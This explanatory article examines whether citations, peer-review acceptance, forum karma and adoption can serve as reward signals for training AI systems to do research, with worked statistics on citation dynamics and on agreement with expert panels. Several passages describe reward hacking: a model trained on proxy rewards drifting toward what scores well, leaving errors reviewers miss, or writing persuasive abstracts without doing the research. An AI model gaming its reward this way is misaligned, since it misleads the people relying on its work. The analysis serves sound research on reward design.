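# Citations, acceptance and adoption as reward signals for research quality

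## What the signals are and what a reward needs from them

Research communities judge their own work when authors cite papers, reviewers accept or reject them, readers upvote forum posts, and engineers reuse code. One proposal for training AI systems to do research is to turn these judgements into rewards, so that a system learns to produce work that a community later takes up. The proposal appeals most in fields where nobody can check results automatically, such as AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

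Suppose an AI system proposes a hundred ideas for alignment research. Training the system to produce more ideas like the better ones requires a numerical score for each idea. A proof checker can supply such scores in mathematics, and a test suite can in programming, but no such test exists for these ideas.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why. It sorts research tasks by how well people can judge them. A task is crisp if success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Others, such as choosing which research directions deserve resources, are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Alignment is full of such tasks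 because researchers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see whether it does harm. They study stand-ins (honesty tests, weaker models) and then have to judge how much these reveal about the real case. Researchers who try to make AI more capable also find it hard to tell in isolation whether an idea is good, but, as the Alignment Forum post *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out, the answer eventually shows up in benchmark scores.

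Alignment work varies in how easily it can be evaluated. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that empirical alignment work resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and that conceptual work is harder to evaluate because the main check is humans thinking about it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers the easier end, with AI agents working on ten alignment failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The paper warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research. Community signals are a candidate reward for the work that is harder to evaluate.

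### Four families of signal

A paper is cited when later papers list it among the work they drew on. Fields differ in how much they cite, and older papers have had longer to collect citations, so analysts usually work with normalized citations. *Citation models and research evaluation* (Traag, 2022) gives a simple version, which divides a paper's count by the average for papers from the same field and year, so that a value of 2 means twice the average. A usable count takes several years to build up, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025).

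Acceptance is a conference's or journal's decision to publish a paper. Editors or programme chairs decide on the advice of a few reviewers, usually within months of submission and before most of the field has read the work. The decision is a yes or a no, so it carries less information than the reviewers' scores.

Karma is the vote total on a forum post, and some forums weight each vote by the voter's standing. Most votes arrive within days. Karma matters more for alignment than for most fields because alignment researchers publish much of their work as posts. Altmetrics are the equivalent for papers and count social media posts, news stories and saves. *Distinguishing articles in questionable and non-questionable journals using quantitative indicators* (2024) suggests that altmetrics may align only loosely with research fields' own notions of quality.

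Adoption is other people's use of a paper's method, code, model or dataset, whether or not they cite the paper. Download counts and software dependency lists record some of this use. A convenient tool can gain users within weeks, while a method may take years to gain them. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) mentions benchmarks that count adoption alongside awards, media attention and patents.

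### What "quality" covers

People who study research evaluation tend to divide quality into rigour, originality and value. For judging a reward, it helps to use slightly different categories, namely correctness and rigour, importance, and usefulness to later work. Thelwall and Yang define rigour as the extent to which findings are reliable and the researchers took enough care to reduce the chance of false conclusions. Importance is how much the answer matters, to science or to anyone else. Usefulness to later work is how much other researchers can build on the research.

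A study's importance can differ from its usefulness. Thelwall and Yang give the example of a study that disproves earlier ones and so ends a line of enquiry. It may be very important but attract few citations, because nobody continues that line. Originality mostly affects importance, because a result that everyone already knows adds little. However, a replication is unoriginal by design and can still be very valuable.

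The signals do not cover these parts of research quality evenly. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) argues that citations best reflect impact on science, and that counts may undervalue work whose strength is its rigour, novelty or effect on society. This is a problem for alignment because developers rely on a safety test's correctness when deciding whether to release a model. A test that hundreds of researchers adopt scores very well on usefulness even if it does not measure what its designers think it measures.

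### From signal to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure assigns it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. In a common variant, which Kale and colleagues apply to research ideas, the model writes several ideas for the same research goal. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each idea's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, four ideas with rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 5 have an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the best idea gets +1.67 and the worst gets −1. Training then makes the best idea more likely and the worst less likely. If all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the group. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much from its original version.

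When no one can measure the quality a developer wants, this procedure needs a measurable signal in its place, called a proxy reward. A community signal can become a proxy reward in two ways.

The developer can wait for the real outcome. For the hundred ideas, this means someone has to carry out each project, write it up and publish it, and the field then needs a few years to respond. Training runs need many thousands of scored outputs, so waiting is unworkable for all but the fastest signals. Even karma requires people to read a hundred posts.

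The alternative is a reward model, which is trained on past outcomes to predict the score a new output would get. Kale and colleagues took computer science papers published from 2010 to 2024 and their citation counts as of March 2026. They used a language model to extract each paper's research goal and central idea, leaving out the results. They then sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year and trained a reward model to predict the class from the goal and the idea. A separate model wrote new ideas and received the predicted class, rescaled to run from 0 to 5, as its reward. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a reward model trained on citations, called Scientific Judge.

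A reward model that predicts citations can score a paper in seconds, but its prediction errors add to the error of using citations to measure quality. If the predictions are related to quality only through citations, the two correlations multiply. For example, if citations correlate with quality at 0.5 and predictions correlate with citations at 0.6, predictions correlate with quality at only 0.3. High accuracy at predicting citations therefore doesn't show that a model predicts quality well.

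A good reward needs four properties. It needs validity, which here means that it ranks better work higher. The easiest way to increase it should be to do better research. It has to arrive in time to be used in training. It also needs coverage, a meaningful value for every output the system might produce, including negative results and ideas that no one has yet tried. Work that nobody submits has no acceptance decision, and a citation count of zero may mean that a paper is bad or only that nobody has seen it.

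Validity is the hardest of these to establish because quality can't be measured directly. Traag calls this the fundamental problem of research evaluation. Researchers instead compare signals with expert ratings, replications or other signals, each of which has its own flaws.

### When a signal becomes a target

A reward differs most from an ordinary statistic in its need to resist manipulation. Under Goodhart's law, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) states it, a proxy metric stops being a good measure once it becomes a target for optimization. Traag, for example, cites evidence from Seeber and colleagues (2017) that self-citations increased after Italy introduced an evaluation system for promotions. An author can add a reference to their own earlier paper in a minute, which raises the citation count without improving the research.

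Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, meaning ordinary behaviour before any optimization. Reward hacking happens when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one of their traffic simulations, self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two correlate under normal human driving. When the researchers trained the cars to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than before. They also prove that penalizing departures from the base policy can guarantee some improvement in the true reward, and that a stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty.

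For research, the base policy is what human scientists already do. Nearly every published correlation between citations and quality comes from papers that people wrote, mostly with aims besides being cited. A model trained to maximize predicted citations will write different papers, and the correlation may not hold for them.

A model can also learn to game the reward without intending to cheat. Traag notes, following Smaldino and McElreath (2016), that an evaluation can act as a selective pressure even on scientists who do not respond to it strategically. Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of pressure by strengthening whatever raised the score. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

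The size of a reward signal's correlation with quality therefore matters less than the kind of error in the signal. Random error largely averages out over thousands of training steps. The model learns systematic error, such as extra citations for a fashionable topic, because it points the same way every time. A signal with r = 0.2 and only random error could be a better reward than one with r = 0.5 whose error comes from something the model can produce at will.

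### Reading the correlations

Studies of these signals mostly report correlations, and it is hard to feel what a correlation of 0.3 amounts to. There is a simple conversion. Take two papers at random and ask whether two measures, say citations and expert ratings, put them in the same order. If the measures are jointly normal with correlation r, the chance that they do is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. van Doorn, Ly and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach*, give the relation from which it follows. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two measures order alike minus the share that they order oppositely, and for jointly normal measures tau equals (2/π)·arcsin(r). The two shares add up to one, so the share ordered alike is (1 + tau)/2, which is the formula above.

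| Correlation r | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered alike | 50% | 53% | 56% | 60% | 63% | 67% | 75% | 86% |

*CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (Wuensch, 2015) illustrates the statistic with the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at 0.4. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

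The hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs, and a reward that correlates with quality at 0.3 puts about 2,000 of them in the wrong order. The reward still has some use, because under the same assumptions the idea with the highest reward will on average be about three quarters of a standard deviation better than a typical one. At r = 0.1, the gain shrinks to a quarter of a standard deviation.

Citation counts are far from normal, since a few papers collect most of the citations. Traag concludes that they are approximately lognormal, so their logarithms are roughly normal. Taking logarithms does not change which of two papers has more citations, so the formula works if r is the correlation with log citations. A Spearman rank correlation can be used in place of r, because the two differ by less than 0.02 for jointly normal data. The formula assumes that the two papers are picked at random. Accuracy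 is higher on pairs chosen because one paper has far more citations than the other, since those pairs are easier to order.

Disagreement among experts limits how closely any signal can match their individual judgements. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that two reviewers' scores for the same grant proposal often correlate at only 0.2 to 0.4, so the two would order 56% to 63% of pairs alike. If each score is a shared judgement plus independent noise, even a perfect measure of the shared judgement could correlate with a single reviewer's score at no more than the square root of those values, 0.45 to 0.63, and would match that reviewer on about 65% to 72% of pairs. A signal that agrees with individual reviewers on 60% of pairs is therefore only about 5 to 12 percentage points below the attainable maximum.

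Correlations also shrink when a study includes only work that has already passed a selection, an effect called restriction of range. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives the example of a screening test for pilots that the psychologist Thorndike developed. Test scores correlated with success in training at 0.64 among all applicants, but at only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. The correlation fell because these applicants had such similar scores that their success depended mostly on other factors.

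If two measures are jointly normal and selection on one of them cuts its standard deviation to a fraction u of its original value, their correlation falls from r to ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²). Keeping only the top fifth gives u of about 0.47, which lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.26. The share of pairs that both measures rank in the same order then falls from 67% to 58%.

Grant review shows how measuring outcomes only for selected work can mislead. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) examined 102,740 funded grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all with review scores in the best 20%, and found that the scores discriminated poorly between more and less productive projects. This is good evidence that reviewers cannot rank funded grants by productivity, but weak evidence about whether they can tell those grants from the ones that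 were rejected. Lindner and Nakamura add that the NIH picks about 15% of funded projects out of score order and often negotiates changes before funding them, so the funded work is not a fair sample of what the reviewers scored.

Studies that use only accepted or published papers also tend to understate how well a signal would sort everything that researchers write. But a training run compares ideas that one model wrote for one research goal. If those ideas resemble each other more than the papers in a whole field do, the smaller correlation is the relevant one.

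## How citations accumulate and how long the signal takes

A paper collects citations over years or decades, and its rank among other papers can change a lot in that time. Anyone who uses citations as a reward therefore has to choose when to stop counting. Mathematical models of citation growth help show what an early count misses.

### Preferential attachment

A few papers collect most of the citations, and one explanation is that citations attract more citations. Traag describes a model of this that Derek de Solla Price published in 1976. Papers join the literature one at a time, and each cites a fixed number of earlier papers. The chance that a new paper cites a given earlier one is proportional to the earlier paper's existing citations plus a small constant, which gives uncited papers some chance too. A paper with 50 citations is then about ten times as likely to get the next one as a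 paper with 5. Price called this cumulative advantage, and network scientists call it preferential attachment. It is plausible because researchers often find papers in the reference lists of other papers.

Papers in Price's model don't differ in quality, yet their citation counts become very unequal. If real citations worked only this way, they would measure a paper's age and early luck and be useless as a reward signal for quality.

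However, it is hard to tell from citation histories how much of the inequality arises this way. Suppose one paper attracts 2 citations a year and another attracts 10, only because more people need the second paper's method. After three years they have 6 and 30, and in the fourth year they add 2 and 10. New citations are proportional to old ones, as preferential attachment predicts, even though neither paper's earlier citations led to new ones. Traag makes this point against studies that treat such a correlation as proof of cumulative advantage.

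### A formula for one paper's citations

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, combined preferential attachment with two other ingredients. One is ageing, because a paper's novelty fades. The other is fitness, because papers differ in how strongly they attract citations. Their formula for the citations a paper has at time t after publication is

c(t) = m(exp(L · Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

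Here m is the average number of references in a new paper, which they set to 30 throughout. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which climbs from 0 to 1 as time passes. The remaining symbols take different values for each paper:

- L is the paper's fitness relative to other papers (the original writes it as λ).
- μ, the immediacy, sets how soon the citations come. Φ reaches one half at time exp(μ).
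- σ, the longevity, sets how widely the citations spread out over time.

For a paper with L = 2, μ = 7 and σ = 1, with time measured in days, ln t is 5.90 after one year. This is 1.10 below μ, so Φ is 0.136. Multiplying by L gives 0.271, and 30 × (exp(0.271) − 1) is about 9 citations. In the long run, Φ approaches 1 and the total approaches 30 × (e² − 1), or about 192. The table compares this paper with a less fit but faster one.

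| Citations after | 1 year | 2 years | 30 months | 5 years | 10 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 2, μ = 7 | 9 | 29 | 40 | 90 | 146 | 192 |
| L = 1, μ = 6 | 18 | 32 | 36 | 46 | 50 | 52 |

The faster paper is still ahead after two years, but it ends with about a quarter as many citations as the slower one. A reward based on two-year counts would favour the wrong paper here, even if final citation counts measured quality perfectly.

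Dividing a count by the paper's age, as Kale and colleagues did for their training labels, doesn't fully solve the problem. The slower paper averages 9 citations a year after one year, 18 after five and 12 after fourteen.

Differentiating the formula gives the rate at which a paper gains citations, which is L times an ageing factor that rises and then fades, times (c + m). The rate grows with c, which is preferential attachment, and the m lets a paper with no citations get its first. If the rate did not grow with c, the slower paper would end with mL = 60 citations instead of 192.

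Fitness, L, is the value that best fits the model's curve to a paper's citations. Wang, Song and Barabási define it as the community's collective response to a paper, and deliberately avoid judging the paper's intrinsic value. A correct proof, a famous author or a fashionable topic can each raise L, so the model cannot separate quality from everything else that attracts citations.

It also magnifies small differences in L. Raising L from 2 to 2.4 raises the final total from 192 to about 301. A developer can undo this by using ln(1 + c/30) as the reward, which equals L once the paper has received all its citations, but the reward would still reflect everything that L reflects.

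The model fits many past citation histories well. Forecasting is harder because it requires estimating L, μ and σ from a few years of noisy counts. Wang, Song and Barabási tested its forecasts on *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s that had at least 10 citations in their first five years. For 93.5% of them, the actual count after 30 years fell within the model's range of uncertainty. But a wide enough range would contain almost any count, so the size of the errors matters more. According to the survey *Prediction Methods and Applications in the Science of Science* (2020), other researchers found large average errors and said that the model overfits and can do worse than naive methods.

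Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, ran a longer test on 4,669 physics papers from 1960 to 1968. They fitted each model to a paper's first ten years of citations and forecast its total after fifty years. As a baseline, they assumed that a paper would never be cited again. For the 36% of papers whose citations came earliest, this baseline beat every model they tried. The Wang–Song–Barabási model did best on the other papers, but its average error was still about 40% for those whose citations grew slowest.

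Those slow growers made up 8% of the sample. Two years after publication, their citation counts did not differ significantly from those of the other papers, but after fifty years about 60% of them were among the most cited tenth. Reia and Fontanari conclude that short-term counts are not useful for evaluation. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they included only papers with at least 10 citations in five years, about a fifth of what the journals published. Early counts probably separate that fifth from the rest much better than they rank papers within it.

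### Late recognition

A paper that the field ignores for years and then cites heavily is called a sleeping beauty. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for them among 22 million papers with at least one citation, from all disciplines and more than a century. They gave each paper a "beauty coefficient", based on how far its yearly citations fell below a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to those in its peak year. They divided the shortfall in each year up to the peak by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), then added up the results. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. One with no citations until ten years after publication, when it peaks at 20, scores 90.

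The highest scores went to papers that were rarely cited for most of a century. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, now a standard statistical method, rose sharply starting in 2002. Citations to the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics did the same in 1994. About 80% of the thousand highest-scoring papers got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines, so many of them may have been rarely cited until a different field needed them. When Ke and colleagues reassigned the citations in their physics data by preferential attachment, the extreme cases disappeared.

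Ke and colleagues found that sleeping beauties and ordinary papers lie on a smooth distribution with no gap between them, and they call the phenomenon far from exceptional. Strong cases are still rare, and the imaginary paper with a score of 90 would already be in the top 1%. *On the categorization of scientific citation profiles in computer sciences* (2015) puts 3.7% of computer science papers in a class that has very few citations at first and a single peak at least five years after publication.

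*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) gives reason to think that the few per cent of good papers a reward misses are not a random sample, which makes missing them a more serious problem. The study covered 661,643 research articles from 2001 and measured novelty by the pairs of journals in each article's reference list. A pair counted as new if no earlier paper since 1980 had cited both journals. Each new pair added more to the article's score if other papers rarely cited the two journals alongside the same third journals. Only 11% of articles contained any new pair, and the study classed the top 1% in each field as highly novel.

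Over 15 years, highly novel articles had 57% higher odds of becoming one of the 1% most cited papers in their field than comparable articles with no new pairs. That is a chance of roughly 1.6% rather than about 1%. Highly novel articles also had 15% higher odds of ending in the least cited tenth.

How long citations are counted affects which papers a citation reward favors. When Wang, Veugelers and Stephan counted citations for less than three years, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be top cited. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to show a clear advantage. The long-run success of highly novel articles came from citations in other fields, where their odds of being top cited were 95% higher. They had no significant advantage in their own fields even after 15 years.

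Unusual reference lists are only a rough sign of new ideas. The measure also ignores new pairs that nobody reused within three years, so it leaves out many novel attempts that failed. Including them might make novelty look less rewarding in the long run. The early disadvantage is still a problem because it is a systematic error. A model trained on two-year counts would learn to avoid unusual combinations of ideas, including some of those most likely to be highly cited later.

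### How well early counts predict later ones

For ordinary papers, an early citation count is fairly informative. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo, 2011) compared the citation ranks of Italian publications from 2001 at the end of each year with their ranks at the end of 2008. By the end of 2002, when the papers were one to two years old, the rank correlation was 0.91 in astronomy and just over 0.8 in biochemistry, oncology and neuroscience. By the conversion given earlier, the 2002 counts in these fields order about 80% to 86% of pairs of papers the same way as the 2008 counts. Applied mathematics had the lowest correlation. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the 2008 counts include the early citations.

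Other measurements are less encouraging. *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010) reports a correlation of only 0.59 between papers' citations by the end of 2000 and by the end of 2008. This correlation is based on raw counts, so the few most cited papers strongly influence it. *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013) cites a study that found low correlations between short-term counts and 31-year totals, and even lower ones for highly cited papers. Early counts thus seem to rank most papers tolerably well but to be worst at identifying the most important ones, which is a problem for a reward meant to find breakthroughs.

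*Predicting long-term publication impact through a combination of early citations* (2019) finds that three years of citations predict long-term impact with acceptable accuracy on average, though less well for papers with few or no early citations. About 77% of papers have few or no citations at the end of their publication year, and 14% still do three years later.

Papers with equal citation counts can have very different prospects. Newman (2013), in *Prediction of highly cited papers*, revisited fifty papers that an earlier study had picked as future successes. Over the next five years, they received 15 times as many citations as randomly chosen papers that had started with the same count. Early data can therefore support better forecasts than the raw count alone.

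In computer science, early citation counts used to be an especially weak signal of long-term impact. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) describes an earlier study in which a journal's impact factor, the average number of citations to its recent papers, predicted the long-term ranking of computer science papers better than their own early citations did. Since then, machine learning papers have begun to gather citations faster. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 106,622 papers from leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. Among papers that reached 25 citations, the average time to do so fell from about 1,150 days to about 700. For the most cited fifth, the time to reach 100 citations fell from 1,100 days to 800 during the 2010s.

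Li and colleagues attribute the fall in the average time to reach 25 citations to code sharing and to preprints, which researchers post before or during peer review. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the recent averages include only papers that reached 25 citations quickly. A 2023 paper that will need five years to do so is not in the data yet.

*Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018) reports that computer science papers posted before acceptance had 65% more citations in the calendar year after the conference than papers posted afterwards. The comparison adjusts for the authors' influence, the venue and the time online, but better papers may simply go online sooner. If posting early causes some of the difference, early citation counts partly reward the date of posting.

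Frachtenberg (2023), in *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers*, tracked citations to 2,088 conference papers from 2017 at short intervals. After six months, 57% of the papers had no citations, so a reward based on citations at that point would have scored more than half of them the same. The uncited share fell to 24% after a year and 11% after eighteen months. Among papers cited in the first six months, self-citations made up 56% of the early total on average. The median count kept growing almost linearly for five years, and most papers had not yet reached their peak citation rate.

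These studies measure how fast citations arrive in computing, not whether the early ranking in machine learning holds up better than it used to. Attention in machine learning does concentrate on recent work. In natural language processing, authors cite one-year-old papers more than those of any other age, and *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) finds that citations then decline with a half-life of about four years.

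### The delay against the pace of AI

A wait of two or three years is normal for a university that evaluates its staff, but very long for training an AI system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete half the time. It measures length by the time a skilled person needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

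*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) allows 30 months for an idea to appear in published papers. If the trend continues, a developer who waits that long will see task length double about eight times, growing by a factor of roughly 300. Even in nine months, the average wait for a first citation in Frachtenberg's sample, task length would double two and a half times.

The model that wrote the papers is obsolete by the time their scores arrive. With a 30-month wait, a developer would get only four rounds of reinforcement learning in a decade. The scores could still help to train a newer model, but they would be based on the ideas of a much weaker one, so the developer would learn little from them about the newer model's mistakes or strengths.

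Training a reward model on past papers avoids the wait for citations, but the labels then come from older papers. In 2026, only papers from 2021 or earlier have a full five-year count. A model trained on those counts learns what researchers valued between 2021 and 2026, for ideas that were new in 2021. An idea that was original then may be routine now, and a question few people cared about may have become urgent. Shorter counts allow more recent papers but are less stable, so in *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) train on one- to five-year horizons together.

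A paper's citations depend partly on later events, so more data from the past won't fix this. Wang, Song and Barabási give the example of older papers on superconductivity, which gained a burst of citations after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. Their model cannot predict such bursts, and a reward model that is given only the paper would have the same difficulty.

The delay could shrink. Traag reviews evidence that attention to papers fades faster than it used to when time is measured in years, but at a steady rate when time is measured by the number of new papers. If AI systems write many more papers, papers may gain and lose citations more quickly. Many of those citations would then come from AI systems, and would be weaker evidence of what human experts find valuable.

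## Citations and forum karma compared with expert judgement

Waiting longer for citations helps only if citations track quality. Comparing them with experts' ratings of the same papers is one way to test this. The largest set of such ratings comes from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research, which directs about £2 billion of funding a year.

### How the REF scores research

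For the 2021 exercise, UK academics submitted between one and five outputs each, mostly journal articles from 2014 to 2020. More than 1,000 experts on 34 field panels assessed the 185,594 outputs. Two panel members independently scored each output for originality, significance and rigour, then agreed on a score. The whole panel discussed the results, and the organisers compared score distributions across panels to keep standards similar. The final scale runs from 1* (recognised nationally) to 4* (world-leading). About a third of the articles got 4* and half got 3*.

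The panels scored carefully but quickly. Each expert had about 370 outputs to assess in roughly a year, and many outputs fell outside every panel member's specialism. The panels also gave one score for all three criteria, so a comparison with REF scores can't show whether citations track a paper's rigour or only its importance.

### Citations against panel scores

The organisers had to delete the scores of individual outputs, but they first let Mike Thelwall and colleagues analyse a provisional set. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* compares these scores with normalized citations for 87,739 articles from 2014 to 2018. The researchers took logarithms of the citation counts before normalizing them, so that a few heavily cited articles would not dominate.

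The rank correlation was positive in all 34 fields and ranged from 0.02 to 0.57, the value for chemistry. It was also consistently high in physics, biology and medicine, and was 0.35 in mathematics. It was weakest in arts and humanities fields, and the samples in classics and theology (70 and 124 articles) were too small to rule out a correlation of zero. If the panels' scores had no ties, then by the conversion given earlier, citations would order about 69% of pairs of chemistry articles and 61% of pairs of mathematics articles the same way as the panels.

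Average scores rose steadily with the logarithm of citations. The average score therefore rose about as much between 10 and 20 citations as between 100 and 200, which is a reason to base a reward on log citations rather than raw counts.

Counting citations for at least five years instead of two barely changed the correlations with the panels' judgements. This supports using the two-year count as a faster reward, but the small difference may be due as much to the panels as to citations, because experts who judge a paper a few years after publication can't easily foresee late recognition either.

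High citation counts did not guarantee high quality. Thelwall and colleagues looked at the 25 most cited articles in each field, and no field had 4* scores for all 25. Seven fields came close, but in most fields an extremely highly cited article was more likely than not to score below 4*. Training a model to maximize citations would reward it most for producing articles in this group.

Normalizing by field can also make citation counts a worse signal of quality. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?*, found that among articles from the same field and year, raw citation counts matched REF scores better than normalized ones in over two thirds of fields, including computer science. They suspect the cause was the normalization method, which categorized articles by journal and so put some in the wrong category.

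The same study tested altmetrics. Reader counts from Mendeley, a reference manager, did almost as well as citations in many fields, but less well in computer science, perhaps because authors who write in LaTeX have less use for Mendeley. Counts of Twitter users who shared an article did less well. In the version published in 2023, Thelwall and colleagues report correlations above 0.3 between tweets and REF scores in only eight fields.

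### Whole departments and single papers

Many older studies found much closer agreement between citations and UK panels, with correlations of 0.7 or even 0.9. Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, attribute most of the difference to the older studies' averaging over whole departments, which partly cancels out errors on single papers.

Suppose every paper from department A deserves a score of 60 and every paper from department B deserves 50. A citation-based score misses the true value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 30. If we compare one paper from each department, the paper from A scores higher only 59% of the time. If we compare the averages of 100 papers from each, the random error shrinks to a tenth of its size and A scores higher 99% of the time.

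Averaging does not remove errors that the papers share. Suppose that A works on theoretical topics that few people cite, which takes 15 points off each of its papers. The 100-paper comparison then favours A only 12% of the time, while a comparison of single papers favours A 45% of the time, so averaging makes the wrong answer more likely here.

For the 2014 REF, Traag and Waltman compared the share of a department's outputs that got 4* with the share that were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. They also compared the total numbers of outputs in each group.

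| Correlation across departments | Physics | Chemistry | Computer science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Totals | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The totals are misleading because a large department has more of everything, so the shares are the figures to look at. When Traag and Waltman multiplied two unrelated random measures by the same simulated department sizes, the products correlated at 0.7 to 0.8.

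In computer science, the correlation between departments' 4* shares as judged by panels and as predicted by citations is 0.49. Switching from panels to citations would change the 4* share of half the departments by more than 7 percentage points, which is large given that only 22% of computer science outputs got 4*. The mismatch is partly due to coverage, since computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences and the citation database held only 61% of the outputs they submitted, compared with 95% in physics. The correlation for single computer science papers is probably below 0.49, because averaging usually raises agreement.

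Vucetic, Chanda and colleagues (2017), in *Faculty citation measures are highly correlated with peer assessment*, report a far higher figure for American computer science, a correlation of 0.93 between the combined citation scores of 173 universities and academics' ratings of their doctoral programmes. But the academics rated whole programmes rather than papers, and Vucetic and colleagues think a university's reputation had a sizeable effect on its rating.

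In chemistry, the correlation between citations and expert judgement was 0.57 for single articles in 2021 and 0.83 for departments in 2014. In mathematics, it was 0.35 for articles and 0.39 for departments. The average department submitted about 130 outputs in each field, so averaging should have reduced random errors about equally. Either mathematics departments differ little in quality, or their citation counts contain errors that averaging doesn't remove, which would be more worrying for a reward signal.

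A department-level correlation of 0.86 is very weak evidence that citations can rank single outputs, as a reward must. The correlation may come from differences between departments, such as money or reputation, that don't exist between two ideas from the same model. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018) makes the same point about Italy's national assessment, which treated citation-based scores for some articles and reviewers' scores for others as interchangeable. This requires the two kinds of score to agree on individual articles. Traag and Waltman, who favour comparing departments when the REF judges departments, accept that citations should generally not replace peer review of a single paper.

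Researchers who no longer have individual REF scores use department averages instead. Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, had ChatGPT score articles from their titles and abstracts, then compared each score with the average for the author's department. The correlation reached 0.78 in psychology and neuroscience, but it was inflated because they picked articles only from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring departments. They also point out that strong departments may simply write abstracts that make a better case for their work. A language model trained on such scores could therefore learn to write convincing abstracts without doing the research they describe.

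### How far to trust the experts

A correlation of 0.57 is better than it looks, because the panels aren't always right. Co-authors in different departments sometimes submitted the same article to different panels. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues found in *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (2022) that two panels gave the same article the same score only 59% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 39% agreement, given how many articles got each score.

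If the underlying judgements are jointly normal, 59% agreement means that two panels' judgements correlate at about 0.6. As with the grant reviewers described earlier, this limits how well any measure can correlate with one panel's scores. The limit here is about 0.7 after allowing for ties, so chemistry's 0.57 is quite good and mathematics' 0.35 is about half of what is possible. The limit within a field is probably higher, because panels in different fields apply different criteria, but nobody knows how much higher. Most panels gave matching scores to duplicates within their own field, apparently because they checked for them, and Thelwall and colleagues' best guess of 86% agreement rests on 44 archaeology articles.

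An Italian dataset allows a more direct test, because two reviewers independently scored each paper. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo, 2020) used 4,560 papers from science, engineering, medicine and economics. Each reviewer gave up to 10 points for originality, 10 for rigour and 10 for impact. The researchers predicted the first reviewer's total from citations and, separately, from the second reviewer's total. For single papers, both predictions were typically off by about 3 points.

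So citations did about as well as another expert, but neither did very well. If reviewers' totals have a standard deviation of 5 points, for example, someone who ignored the paper and always guessed the average would typically miss by about 3.4 points. Physics was an exception when the researchers averaged over universities, because two sets of reviewers agreed with each other better than either agreed with citations.

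Biomedicine shows a similar pattern. F1000Prime was a service where experts recommended and rated published papers. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014), which covers about 100,000 papers, finds only slight agreement between experts, yet their scores were related to citation impact. Both findings would be expected if each rating contains some real information and a lot of noise. In evaluations of research teams, *Reliability and Comparability of Peer Review Results* (2013) finds that where experts agreed more with each other, more of their ratings correlated significantly with citations.

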